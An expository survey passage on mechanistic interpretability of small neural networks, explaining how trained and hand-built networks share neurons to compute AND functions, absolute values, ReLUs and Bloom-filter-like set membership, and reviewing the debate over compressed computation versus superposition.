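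After understanding this mechanism, the researchers built a second network that uses only this mechanism. Its two neurons can memorize any number of pairs, as long as no name appears in more than one pair. Training a two-neuron network from scratch produced the same solution, but it did so reliably only with a favorable starting point or extra help, such as the noise from training on small batches.

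The cancelling network discards the athlete's identity because every famous pair leaves both neurons at zero, so a later layer couldn't use their outputs to look up the person's sport. In the voting network, each athlete switches on a different set of three neurons, so later layers can still distinguish the athletes. The researchers therefore expect larger networks to need something like the voting method whenever later computation depends on which name was recognized.

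The cancelling network also depends on precise weights. With eight pairs numbered from 1 to 8, a 10% error in the largest number is 0.8, almost as large as the gap of 1 between neighboring numbers. When the researchers added random noise to their trained two-neuron network, accuracy dropped once the noise reached about 10% of each weight's size, although further training restored it.

The cancelling network needs a different number for each pair, so a million pairs take 20 bits per weight. A 16-bit weight can distinguish at most 65,536 pairs. The voting network can store the same million pairs in weights that are only 0 or 1, but it needs 40 neurons. Adler and Shavit's counting argument applies to both networks, because matching a million first names to a million last names amounts to choosing a permutation. Each network's weights must hold enough bits to specify that permutation, which the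 voting network achieves with many low-precision weights and the cancelling network with a few very precise ones.

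## Small trained networks on logic and set-membership tasks

Proofs and hand-built networks show that suitable weights exist, but only experiments can show whether gradient descent finds them. Researchers have tested this by training networks small enough to inspect weight by weight. In some experiments, the layer has few neurons but each input and output has its own coordinate. In others, the inputs and outputs also have to share dimensions.

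### Absolute values with 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. Their network receives 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1, and must output the absolute value of each. It has only 40 ReLU neurons, and it applies a ReLU to each output. Computing an absolute value exactly takes two dedicated neurons, so 40 neurons can compute 20 of the 100 functions exactly.

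The loss weights each input 0.8 times as much as the one before it, so the first 20 carry 98.8% of the total weight. When the inputs are often nonzero, training gives each neuron a single input. When they are sparse enough, each neuron responds to several inputs, and the network represents more inputs than it has neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important inputs tend to stay dedicated while others are shared. Many shared neurons have one large weight and one or more small ones, so each one's strongest responses nearly always come from the same input.

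Elhage and colleagues worked out how neurons are shared in a network with only a little sharing. Suppose one neuron handles positive values of input a and negative values of input b. With equal weights, it computes ReLU(a − b) and adds the result to both outputs. When a = 1 and b = 0, b's output is wrong by 1, and when a = 0 and b = −1, a's output is wrong by 1. The trained network uses unequal weights. For example, the neuron computes ReLU(2a − b/2) and adds half of the result to a's output and twice the result to b's.

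| Inputs | Neuron | Added to a's output | Added to b's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| a = 0, b = −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

Almost all the interference now falls on b's output, where a second neuron can remove it. If that neuron computes ReLU(a) and subtracts five times the result from b's output, the total when only a is on becomes −1, which the output's ReLU turns into 0. The only error left is the 1/4. This fails when a and b are both on, but that is rare with sparse inputs. (In this bare form the arrangement saves nothing, since two dedicated neurons could do the same work exactly. It pays off only if the second neuron has other uses as well.)

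The experiment was a first sign that training can find shared solutions, but it didn't measure how good they are. Elhage and colleagues point out that the losses at different levels of sparsity can't be compared, because making the inputs sparser changes the task. They also couldn't fully explain a few of the weights, which they believe act as small conditional biases. Newgas objects that the computation in such tasks is largely trivial. Each output depends on only one input, so the network never has to combine two features or tell one pair from another.

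### A dense circuit for universal AND

Newgas trained networks on universal AND, the task of computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Each example has 100 yes/no inputs with exactly three on, and the network has 4,950 outputs, one for each pair. The standard network has 1,000 ReLU neurons followed by a trained linear readout, and other runs used from 20 to 10,000 neurons.

Again, only the neurons are scarce. Every input and every AND has its own coordinate, and the standard network's readout has ten million weights. Newgas calls this compressed computation, and uses "computation in superposition" only for networks whose inputs already overlap.

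When three inputs are on, three of the ANDs are true, 291 pairs have one input on, and 4,656 have neither. A network that always outputs zero would be right on all but three pairs. To prevent the network from learning to do this, Newgas weighted the loss so that the three groups contribute equally, which makes a true AND count 1,552 times as much as a pair with neither input on.

In the trained networks, each neuron's weights take only two values, one positive and one negative, with no discernible pattern in which inputs get which value. Typical values are 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. Only the signs and the ratio of the two values matter, because the readout can rescale the neuron's output. Each neuron's weights average close to zero, and none is negligible.

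For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four classes. Class A has the positive weight on both inputs, class B1 has it only on the first, class B2 only on the second, and class C has the negative weight on both. With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, a neuron's output is as follows.

| Class | Share of neurons | Neither on | Only first on | Only second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
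| A | 9/16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 3/16 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 3/16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | 1/16 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly the AND. For example, when only the first input is on, A and B1 both output 0.15 and cancel. When both inputs are on, only A has a nonzero output, which gives 4 × 0.25 = 1. The signs are the same as in the readout for random weights, where neurons with matching signs count positively and the others negatively. This readout also uses class averages, so each neuron in the small class C gets about nine times the readout weight of a neuron in class A. Newgas saw this difference in the trained readouts.

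For every pair of inputs, each neuron belongs to one of the four classes, so every neuron contributes to all 4,950 outputs. The same neurons can also compute other logical functions. For example, class C outputs 0.05 only when neither input is on, so multiplying its average by 20 gives "neither". Three inputs give eight classes, enough to compute any function of three inputs, but the smallest class would have only about 16 of the 1,000 neurons, so its average would be noisy.

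The noise comes from the other active inputs. If both inputs of a pair are on, the third active input adds either 0.1 or −0.25, and a class A neuron outputs 0.35 or 0 instead of 0.25. Individual neurons are therefore unreliable, but there are about 560 of them in class A, and their average is about 0.26. With the weights and bias above, the readout of a true AND comes to about 1.05 and typically varies by 0.03. For false ANDs it averages zero, with a typical error of 0.06 if one input is on and 0.12 if neither is. (The last figure is the largest because all four classes are then active, including the small class C.)

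If these errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of the 4,656 errors for pairs with neither input on is about 0.43. A threshold at 1/2 would therefore usually classify all 4,950 pairs correctly, with about a fifth as many neurons as a solution that uses dedicated neurons. This standard is looser than the one in the theorems, which do not guarantee any saving with so few inputs.

### Why training doesn't find the sparse construction

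In the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, weights are 0 or 1, and most are 0. Newgas compares this construction with the dense circuit by estimating how much a readout varies. If each weight is u with probability p and l otherwise, and s inputs are active, the total input to a neuron has a variance of about (u − l)²·s·p(1 − p).

For the sparse construction, whose p shrinks as the layer gets wider, this gives the earlier readout variance of about s/(√d·log²m) for m inputs. In the dense circuit, p is constant and each class contains a fixed share of the d neurons. The differences between the classes shrink as more inputs are on, so the readout has to magnify them by about √s, which adds a second factor of s to the variance and makes it s²/d. The dense circuit's variance therefore falls faster as the layer gets wider, as 1/d rather than 1/√d.

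However, these formulas can't explain what training found in the standard network. The dense circuit has lower variance than the sparse construction only if s is below √d/log²m, which is about 1.5 for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, but s was 3. With all constants set to 1, the variance is 0.009 for the dense circuit and 0.0045 for the sparse construction. By this measure, the dense circuit would have lower variance only above about 4,000 neurons, yet the same two-valued pattern also appeared in much narrower layers.

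A more likely reason is that the sparse construction isn't sparse at this size. Its connection probability is about 0.67, so each neuron would read about two thirds of the inputs. In layers with fewer than about 450 neurons, the formula gives a probability above 1. With so many connections, the main error is systematic, which variance doesn't measure. The readout only adds, so the other active inputs always push it upwards. With three inputs on, it averages 1.67 for a true AND, 1.34 for a pair with one input on and 1.05 for a pair with neither, though the last two should be 0. The dense circuit removes these shifts by subtracting classes B1 and B2.

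Newgas also used weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and so favors spreading a computation over many neurons. For example, one weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while ten weights of 0.1 have the same sum but a penalty of 0.1.

Training spread every AND over the whole layer even when the layer had 4,950 neurons or more, enough to give each pair its own neuron and make no errors. The dense circuit therefore does not result from a shortage of neurons. At these sizes, it is less accurate than the solution with dedicated neurons.

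The circuit depends on sparse inputs. Once about ten of the 100 inputs were active, training began to tend toward degenerate solutions, especially in layers with no more neurons than inputs. Some networks left the first layer at its random starting values and trained only the readout. Others output about 0.4 times the number of active inputs in the pair instead of computing the AND, so a pair with one input on got 0.4 and a pair with both on got 0.8. For a scaled sum, a factor of 0.4 minimizes this loss, which weights the two cases equally.

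Newgas doesn't explain why training settles on these particular values, and he says his error estimates rest on approximations he hasn't proved. He also expects that larger models won't have weights with only two values, because such weights improve the loss by only a constant factor over other random weights. In the 100-ReLU task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found a different pattern, with large positive weights on each input's codeword and small negative weights elsewhere.

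### Reading a formula from the signs of the weights

Adler and Shavit's construction assigns each AND a codeword, and both inputs of the AND connect to the same neurons. Adler, Shavit and Dan Alistarh call this idea feature channel coding, and they tested whether training produces such codewords in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*.

Their introductory network has 16 yes/no inputs, 16 neurons and one output. The inputs are split into eight pairs, and the network has to learn a hidden formula that is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on. For one such formula, the structure of the trained weights becomes visible if we put the two inputs of each pair side by side and keep only the neurons with a positive weight on the output. In those neurons, the two inputs of a pair have almost identical weights, and the neurons where both weights are positive form the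 pair's codeword. For example, x3 AND x11 has the codeword {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15}, and x9 AND x13 has {0, 6, 8, 14}. The biases are negative, so a neuron responds strongly only if two of its inputs are on.

The codewords overlap, so false pairs also produce some response. The inputs x3 and x4 belong to different pairs but share neurons 0 and 4. Neurons with negative output weights counteract this. Neuron 3, for example, has positive weights on both x3 and x4, so it fires for this false pair and lowers the output. Its weights on the true pair, x3 and x11, have opposite signs, so it barely fires for that pair. The trained network for recognizing athletes' names also combined evidence for true pairs with evidence against false ones.

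This regularity makes it possible to recover the hidden formula without running the network. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit take the absolute values of the first layer's weights and match each input with the one whose weights correlate most closely with its own. Absolute values help because paired inputs have equal weights in some neurons and opposite weights in others. In tests on ten random formulas at each of several sizes, the method almost always recovered the whole formula when the network had enough training data to generalize well.

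None of this required superposition. With 16 neurons for eight ANDs, training could have given each AND its own neuron, with no interference. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit suggest, but haven't proved, that gradient descent tends to find solutions with overlapping codewords because there are far more of them than solutions without overlap. This fits Newgas's finding that training spreads ANDs over the whole layer even when there is room to separate them.

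A second set of experiments did make neurons scarce. The formulas had 32 inputs and up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each, and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. At all three sizes, errors began when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit therefore acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition.

They explain the limit by counting positive weights. With 32 neurons and 32 inputs, the first layer has 1,024 weights. About half of the neurons have a positive output weight, and about half of the weights in those neurons are positive, which leaves about 256 positive weights. An AND needs four of them in the same neuron, so there is room for about 64 groups of four, or two for each of 32 ANDs. At all three sizes, errors began when the average number of groups per AND fell below about two, and the networks had no other method for computing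 the ANDs.

The same estimate suggests that the limit need not always equal the number of neurons. With j neurons and ℓ inputs, jℓ/32 ANDs can have two groups each, which equals j only because ℓ was 32. With 64 inputs, the limit would be twice the number of neurons, if the estimate still holds. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit also report that networks could handle many more ANDs if each AND had only two inputs, because the groups then overlap more.

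Computing a single yes/no output is also easier than universal AND, because the individual ANDs don't have to be readable. To test a harder case, they added more outputs, each with its own formula, to a network with 32 inputs and 32 neurons. Each formula combined eight ANDs of four inputs each. With two formulas, the network got both outputs right on 97.3% of test inputs, and with three it got all of them right on 95.1%. With four formulas, there were as many ANDs as neurons, and the error rate rose to about a third. Most neurons contributed mainly to one output, so the formulas largely used separate neurons.

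In another test, the network had to determine whether a string of 128 bits contained four consecutive ones. Such a run can start at 125 positions, and the network had 128 neurons, so again neurons weren't scarce. Each possible run had a codeword of about 13 neurons. Only 70 neurons belonged to any codeword, and two codewords shared 2.35 neurons on average, about as many as random sets of the same size drawn from those 70 would share. The network was trained only to answer yes or no, but a simple decoder that used only the codewords and the neurons' outputs located every run correctly in 82.6% of test cases, so the individual ANDs were present in the layer.

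But the codewords are only part of the mechanism. In a network with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the codewords had formed by the second of 20 passes through the training data, when the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only after the network had developed the neurons that provide evidence against false answers.

### A network that works like a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is a compact way of storing a set. It consists of a list of bits that all start at 0 and a fixed rule, the hash, that assigns each possible item a few positions in the list. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To check whether an item is in the set, the program looks at the bits at that item's positions. If any of them is 0, the item is certainly absent, so a Bloom filter never produces false negatives. If all are 1, the item is probably present, but other items may have set those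 bits, so false positives are possible.

Suppose the set contains "cat" and "dog", and each word has three positions.

| Word | Positions | Positions set to 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 4, 6 | 3 | present |
| dog | 2, 4, 9 | 3 | present |
| fox | 1, 2, 9 | 3 | present (false positive) |
| owl | 3, 4, 6 | 2 | absent |

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), Gibson trained a small ReLU network on a task that a Bloom filter can solve. Each example is a random set of tokens from a vocabulary. The network receives the sum of the tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive number, and has to assign equal probability to every token in the set and zero to all others. The vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the network's state, so tokens share dimensions at both the input and the output, and each neuron is used for many tokens. This makes the task harder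 than those of Elhage and colleagues and Newgas, where every input and output had its own coordinate.

Gibson also describes a construction that solves the task. Each token gets a random set of positions, and the input is the weighted sum of the chosen tokens' sets. If "cat" has positions 1, 4 and 6 with weight 0.7, and "dog" has positions 2, 4 and 9 with weight 1, then position 4 holds 1.7, positions 1 and 6 hold 0.7, and positions 2 and 9 hold 1. The layer can then make all the nonzero values equal with one ReLU per position, because x − ReLU(x − b) equals b if x is at least b, and 0 if x is 0. With b = 0.5, all five positions end up at 0.5 and the rest stay at 0.

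Each token's score is then proportional to the number of its positions that are on, so "cat", "dog" and "fox" tie for the highest score. The network converts scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. If each position adds 5 to the score, "cat", "dog" and "fox" each get a probability of about a third, and "owl" gets less than 1% of that. A false positive therefore only adds a token to the set.

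### How closely the trained network matches

The weights from tokens to neurons fall into two clusters, one of which marks the positions in each token's hash. The weights from neurons to output scores also form two clusters, and the negative weights connect each neuron to exactly the tokens whose hashes include it. The construction predicts this match, because the layer has to subtract the excess from the same positions that the tokens fill.

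The network's errors also look like those of a Bloom filter. It usually gives almost all the probability to the correct tokens. In a small, clearly separate group of cases, it gives about as much probability to another token, whose positions are all covered by those of the correct tokens. Tokens with all but one position covered receive a small probability, about the same for each. The network also handles sets somewhat larger than those it was trained on.

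Gibson then expressed the network's state in terms of hash positions and compared it before and after the hidden layer. Before the layer, the values at the covered positions vary widely and form clusters that seem to correspond to how many tokens share a position. Afterwards, the values lie in a narrow range, which is consistent with the layer making them equal.

Most answers here are almost exact and a few are clearly wrong, whereas in Newgas's circuit every readout is slightly wrong and the typical error falls only as 1/√d. With w positions, h positions per token and n tokens in the set, the chance that a given token outside the set is a false positive is about (1 − e^(−hn/w))^h. This chance is lowest when h is about 0.69·w/n. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) gives this standard formula in a study of attention heads.

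For sets of eight tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 256 positions, the best h is 22. The chance of a false positive is then about 2 in 10 million per token, or 1% for the whole vocabulary. Adding 38 positions makes false positives ten times rarer, whereas making the typical error of Newgas's circuit ten times smaller would require a layer 100 times as wide.

Overlap between the tokens in a set makes false positives less likely, despite the usual advice to minimize it. Eight hashes of 22 positions normally cover about half of the 256 positions. If they didn't overlap, they would cover 176, and false positives would be more than a thousand times as likely. The tokens in a set should therefore share as many positions as possible, but Gibson notes that this isn't true of the vocabulary as a whole.

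The task involves less computation than universal AND. The network has to determine whether each token is present, regardless of its weight. This function is nonlinear but doesn't combine tokens. The layer does much the same thing as an error-correction layer, which removes unwanted variation from stored yes/no values.

Gibson's explanation of the trained network is also incomplete. The positive weights within a token's hash vary in size, whereas the construction makes them equal. When he estimated the chosen tokens' scores from these weights alone, they differed too much to produce the nearly equal probabilities that the network outputs. Something else must even out the scores, perhaps the small weights outside the hashes, which his estimate ignores. The estimate does explain why the network rejects a token with even one uncovered position, because the missing position lowers that token's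 score by much more than the chosen tokens' scores differ from one another. It is also unknown how the number of positions per token in a trained network changes as the network grows, and whether that number follows the Bloom filter formula.

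## The dispute over computing 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons

Seemingly unimportant details of a task can affect whether training produces a shared solution. The best-studied example is a network with 50 neurons that has to compute 100 ReLU functions, which three papers have examined. The first presented it as a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. The second traced its good score to a side effect of the architecture. The third removed that side effect, changed the loss, and obtained a network that seems to compute in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, is an author of all three.

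### The original model

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) built the network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* as a test case for parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into separate computations. Each of its 100 inputs takes a random value between −1 and 1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise zero. For each input x, the network has to output x + ReLU(x).

A fixed random matrix first maps the inputs to a 1,000-dimensional state, giving each input a unit vector. The 50 neurons take weighted sums of this state, and a residual connection adds their results to the original state. The network then reads each output along the direction of the corresponding input. The residual connection is meant to supply the x in x + ReLU(x), leaving the neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs.

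The baseline is the dedicated-neuron solution, which computes 50 of the ReLUs with one neuron each and omits the other 50. For an input x, omitting its ReLU gives a squared error of x² when x is positive and 0 when x is negative. The average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and x is positive half the time, so the average error is 1/6 for each omitted ReLU. Averaged over all 100 functions, the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network reached a loss of about 0.06. The baseline and the losses compared with it are divided by the probability that an input is on.

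The network also treated all its inputs alike. When Braun and colleagues set one input to 1 and the others to 0, the matching output was about 1.6 instead of 2, so the neurons supplied roughly 0.6 of every ReLU. Dedicated neurons would compute half of the ReLUs fully and the rest not at all. The network looked like it was computing in superposition because it had a lower loss and spread its computation evenly over twice as many functions as it had neurons.

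Braun and colleagues were cautious about that reading because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than a network computing in superposition should. They couldn't settle the matter, so they chose a separate name, "compressed computation". They also reported choosing 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the dedicated-neuron baseline at that size. Smaller spaces caused more interference and worse performance.

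### How the residual connection changed the task

In June 2025, Jai Bhagat and colleagues re-examined the model in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. Their explanation starts from the fact that 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only nearly perpendicular, with any two typically overlapping by about 0.03.

Suppose the directions of inputs 1 and 2 overlap by exactly 0.03, and only input 1 is on, with value 1. The residual connection contributes 1 to output 1, as intended, but it also contributes 0.03 to output 2, which should be zero. To get output 2 right, the neurons have to add −0.03. Across all inputs, what the neurons have to produce is

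y = ReLU(x) + Mx.

The entry of M in row i and column j is minus the overlap between directions i and j, and the diagonal is zero. M is called the mixing matrix because it mixes other inputs into each target. The neurons must therefore compute both 100 ReLUs and 9,900 small linear corrections. Bhagat and colleagues proved that the original network is equivalent to a single layer trained directly on these targets, with no embedding or residual connection. This simpler layer let them vary M while keeping everything else fixed.

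With the M that the embedding produces, the layer reproduced the original results, and a random symmetric M gave almost exactly the same losses. With M set to zero, the layer's loss on sparse inputs no longer fell below 0.0833. When layers were trained using random matrices with increasingly large entries, the loss fell steadily until the entries had a standard deviation of about 0.03, then rose.

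These results could still fit the original interpretation if mixing merely helped training reach a good solution, which would then work without mixing. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by taking a layer trained with mixing and continuing its training on clean targets. The loss immediately returned to the dedicated-neuron level, whereas a layer that already knew how to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons should have kept its advantage.

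They also explained the puzzle about sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, which made two different solutions look like one that works at every sparsity. When inputs are on at least a fifth of the time, training produces the second solution, which gives half the functions their own neurons and adds a constant offset to the other outputs. This solution also beats 0.0833 on dense inputs.

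### Why extra errors made the task easier

A case with one neuron and two inputs shows how a layer can do better when it has more to correct. On clean targets, the right outputs are (1, 0) when the first input is 1 and (0, 1) when the second is. One neuron can only output multiples of a single pair of numbers. Whichever pair it uses, the squared errors for the two cases add up to at least 1.

If each input mixes into the other's target with weight 0.5, the targets become (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which are much more alike. A neuron that outputs (0.75, 0.75) in both cases has a total squared error of 0.25. Negative inputs now have nonzero targets too, (0, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and if the neuron outputs zero for them, they add another 0.5 to the error. The total error is 0.75, still below 1.

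In the full model, M enlarges the targets along some directions of the 100-dimensional output space and shrinks them along others. Fifty neurons can cover the 50 directions where the targets are largest and lose relatively little on the rest. Consistent with this account, Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons' trained input and output weights lay mostly within the 50 directions that M enlarges, and that the two weight matrices together preserved about 50 directions and strongly weakened the others.

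The size of the gain is also consistent with this explanation. For random directions like those in the embedding, the lowest squared error that any 50 neurons could reach on the mixed targets, with one input on, is about 0.057, close to the trained network's 0.06. The original comparison set that score against a baseline of 0.0833, which comes from the clean task. On the mixed task, a dedicated-neuron solution that ignored the mixing would score about 0.116.

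The title includes "probably" because the explanation is incomplete. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights from M alone by factoring it into two matrices, one with no negative entries. These weights gave a loss below 0.0833 for a range of mixing strengths, but they were less sparse than the trained network's weights and had a higher loss. Nobody has fully reverse-engineered the original network.

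### Why squared error discourages sharing

On clean targets, training with squared error gives half the functions their own neurons and drops the others. Simple storage already shows why. Suppose a layer has to store T yes/no features in D dimensions, each feature is on with probability p, and every readout is a weighted sum. If the features have random directions and the readouts are scaled as well as possible, the mean squared error per feature is

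Tp/(T + D).

If D of the features have a dimension each, and the layer always reports the value p for the others, the error is

p(1 − p)(T − D)/T.

For 100 features, 50 dimensions and p = 0.02, the shared code has an error of 0.0133 and dedicated storage has an error of 0.0098. Dedicated storage has the lower error for every p and every T above D, because T² is always larger than (1 − p)(T² − D²). Making features rarer doesn't give the shared code an advantage, because both errors shrink almost in proportion to p. Sharing was better in the earlier example of two features with opposite directions in one dimension, where each readout passed through its own ReLU, which removed the interference.

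Random directions are not the best possible ones, so a better code might do better than this comparison suggests. For the ReLU task, a short geometric argument largely rules this out. If one input is turned on at a time, with value 1, the 100 correct outputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The network's output is always a weighted sum of 50 fixed vectors, one per neuron, so all its outputs lie in a 50-dimensional subspace. The squared distances from the 100 correct outputs to any such subspace add up to exactly 50, so no choice of weights can bring the total squared error below 50. Dedicated neurons reach this limit, which is the familiar 0.0833 when averaged over input values.

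So a shared solution can at best match dedicated neurons when only one input is on. The functions that share neurons also interfere with each other when several inputs are on.

Two solutions can have the same average squared error but make very different errors. The best solution that shares neurons between functions outputs 0.5 where it should output 1, and is typically off by 0.05 on each of the 99 outputs that should be zero. Its squared errors add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for every input. Dedicating each neuron to one function gives a squared error of 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, which also averages 0.5.

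Raising errors to the fourth power breaks the tie in favor of the shared solution. Four errors of 0.5 add as much to the loss as one error of 1 when squared (4 × 0.25 = 1), but only a quarter as much at the fourth power (4 × 0.0625 = 0.25). In the comparison above, the shared solution's loss is now about 0.063 per input, while the loss with dedicated neurons is still 0.5.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

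Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original model's designers, suggested changing the loss, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried it in July 2026. They removed the residual connection, which sets M to zero, and trained the 50 neurons to output ReLU(x) for each of the 100 inputs. Each input was on with probability 0.02, so on average two were on at a time.

Removing the residual connection wasn't enough. When trained on squared error, the network still computed only half the functions, but when trained on the mean fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the functions' errors by the mean error. The ratio was 0.999 under squared error, almost exactly what it would be if half the errors were zero and the others were equal. It was about 0.03 under the fourth power.

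Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave errors about as even as an exponent of 4 did, with ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. With the residual connection removed, restoring the 1,000-dimensional embedding of the inputs did not change the solution.

When the loss is the fourth power of the error, a network that dedicates each neuron to one function has about 28 times the trained network's loss. Adding a constant offset to the outputs of the 50 omitted functions lowers this only to 26 times. A network with random weights has 56 times the trained network's loss, about the same as a network that always outputs zero, which fails on all 100 functions instead of 50. The fourth power makes these gaps look large, since 28 times the loss corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times as big.

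Without M, the network has no mixing to exploit, and 50 neurons dedicated to one function each can't compute all 100 functions, so the improvement has to come from sharing neurons between functions.

### How the shared solution works

Each input has large positive weights (0.34 on average) to five to seven neurons and small negative weights (about −0.02) to the rest. The neurons with large weights form the input's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords.

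If one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the neurons in its codeword output about 0.34, while the others receive −0.02 and output 0. If the input is −1 instead, the signs reverse, so the codeword neurons output 0 and each of the others outputs about 0.02. The neurons therefore transmit each input's positive values and almost eliminate its negative ones, even though no neuron is used for that input alone.

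The readout recovers each function from its codeword. Its weights nearly match (cosine similarity 0.996) a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, which is the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Because codewords overlap so little, these weights read each function from roughly the neurons that encode it.

Codewords of about five neurons are a good choice because larger ones would force some pairs of functions to share more than one neuron, the same problem that limited the number of copies in the embedded circuits. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and a codeword of five contains 10 of them, so up to 122 codewords could fit without any two sharing more than one neuron. A codeword of six contains 15 pairs, so at most 81 could fit, which is too few for 100 functions. Sharing two neurons instead of one roughly doubles the leak between two functions, so the resulting error, raised to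 the fourth power, is about 16 times as large.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codeword identifies the function by taking the neuron outputs that one input produces and placing them on the codeword neurons of another input. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the one corresponding to the second input. So the readout depends on which neurons are active, not on the slight differences in how strongly they respond.

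The outputs are systematically too small. Each function has a slope of about 0.81 for positive inputs, so an input of 1 gives about 0.81 instead of 1. Shrinking the outputs also reduces the leakage into the other 99, and it adds little to the loss because an error of 0.19 raised to the fourth power is only 0.0013. Under squared error, the best shared solution would shrink its outputs much further, to 0.5, because squaring gives more weight to many small leaks.

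### How much of the network three numbers describe

If this account is right, a much simpler network should work almost as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the trained codewords but replaced all the weights with a recipe with three adjustable numbers: the input weight inside a codeword, the input weight outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse readout. This network's loss was 1.13 times the trained network's.

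They then replaced the trained codewords as well, using designed codes with codewords of various lengths. The designed codes in the table below have five neurons per codeword, the length of the best code. Some were fully random, and others were balanced, meaning that every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. To reduce overlaps, they repeatedly picked two connections between functions and neurons, swapped their neurons, and kept the swap unless it increased the sum of squared overlaps.

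| Codewords | Input weights | Readout | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Balanced | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Balanced, overlaps reduced | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained | Two values | Pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained | Two values | Trained | 1.06 |
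| Trained | Fitted one by one | Pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained | Trained | Trained | 1.00 |

The best designed code does as well as the trained one, so the particular codewords that training produced hardly matter, as long as they have a suitable length and overlap little. This is encouraging for anyone building such a network by hand, because the recipe needs no trained weights, although it came from studying a trained network.

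The last 13% is only partly understood. The large input weights vary from neuron to neuron, and making them uniform hurts performance. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights of a balanced code, in which every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, they varied nearly as much. The readout's small departures from a pseudoinverse are also unexplained. Replacing the finished network's readout with a pseudoinverse raises the loss by 15%, but a network trained with a pseudoinverse readout from the start ends up only 5% worse.

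The solution resembles both the hashes in Gibson's trained network and the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed in theory. It matches the theory only loosely, because the proofs concern ANDs of yes/no inputs, while this network computes ReLUs of continuous inputs.

### Whether the changed loss makes the result artificial

One objection is that the experimenters got sharing by choosing a loss that favors it. By the original measure, mean squared error, the shared network is worse than dedicated neurons. Borobia and colleagues trained networks on the same task under both losses, with inputs on 1% of the time. The mean squared error was 0.00119 for the network trained on fourth-power loss and 0.00083 for the one trained on squared error. Dividing the second figure by 0.01, the probability that an input is on, gives 0.083, which matches the dedicated-neuron baseline.

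Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found far lower squared errors for the shared network than for dedicated neurons, but they measured each output's error only when its own input was positive. This leaves out leaks into outputs that should be zero. With a slope of 0.81, a function's own error is small, and nearly all of the shared network's squared error comes from those leaks. Whether the shared network is more accurate therefore depends on whether many small false signals matter less than a missing function.

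Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim chose the fourth power because it penalizes large errors more, and they don't present it as a model of how language models are trained. They argue that the result isn't just an artifact of one loss, because sharing appeared at every exponent above 2 that they tried, including 2.5. Squared error therefore looks like a boundary case. They also wanted to test interpretability methods on a network that computes in superposition by a known mechanism, which doesn't require a realistic loss.

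The geometric argument supports treating squared error as the special case, because it applies only when readouts are linear and every squared error counts equally. The earlier trained networks that shared neurons each failed at least one of these conditions. Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to each output, Newgas gave true ANDs far more weight than false ones, and Gibson's network turned its scores into probabilities.

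Inside a deep network, no loss applies directly to the intermediate values, so their errors matter only through their effect on what later layers compute. A later layer that applies a threshold removes small leaks, but it can't recover a feature that the earlier layer dropped. One large error is then far more harmful than many small errors with the same sum of squares.

Borobia and colleagues' tests illustrate this. They gave their trained networks yes/no inputs and applied a threshold to every output. With a single input on, the squared-error network got all the outputs right only 49% of the time, as one would expect if it handles half the functions. The fourth-power network was right in every trial with three inputs on, and in 84% of trials with four. (They also found that the squared-error network behaves almost linearly on these inputs. Dedicated neurons would do the same, because yes/no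 inputs are never negative and so rarely reach the flat part of a ReLU.)

The difference between the losses also appears in wider layers. Borobia and colleagues repeated the comparison in layers of up to 400 neurons, with twice as many features as neurons, and measured how many features can be on before a linear rule with a threshold fails for at least one of them. For the fourth-power networks, this number rose with width: the rule worked with up to four features on at 50 neurons and up to ten at 400. For the squared-error networks, it never worked with more than one. The contrast also held with four times as many features as neurons.

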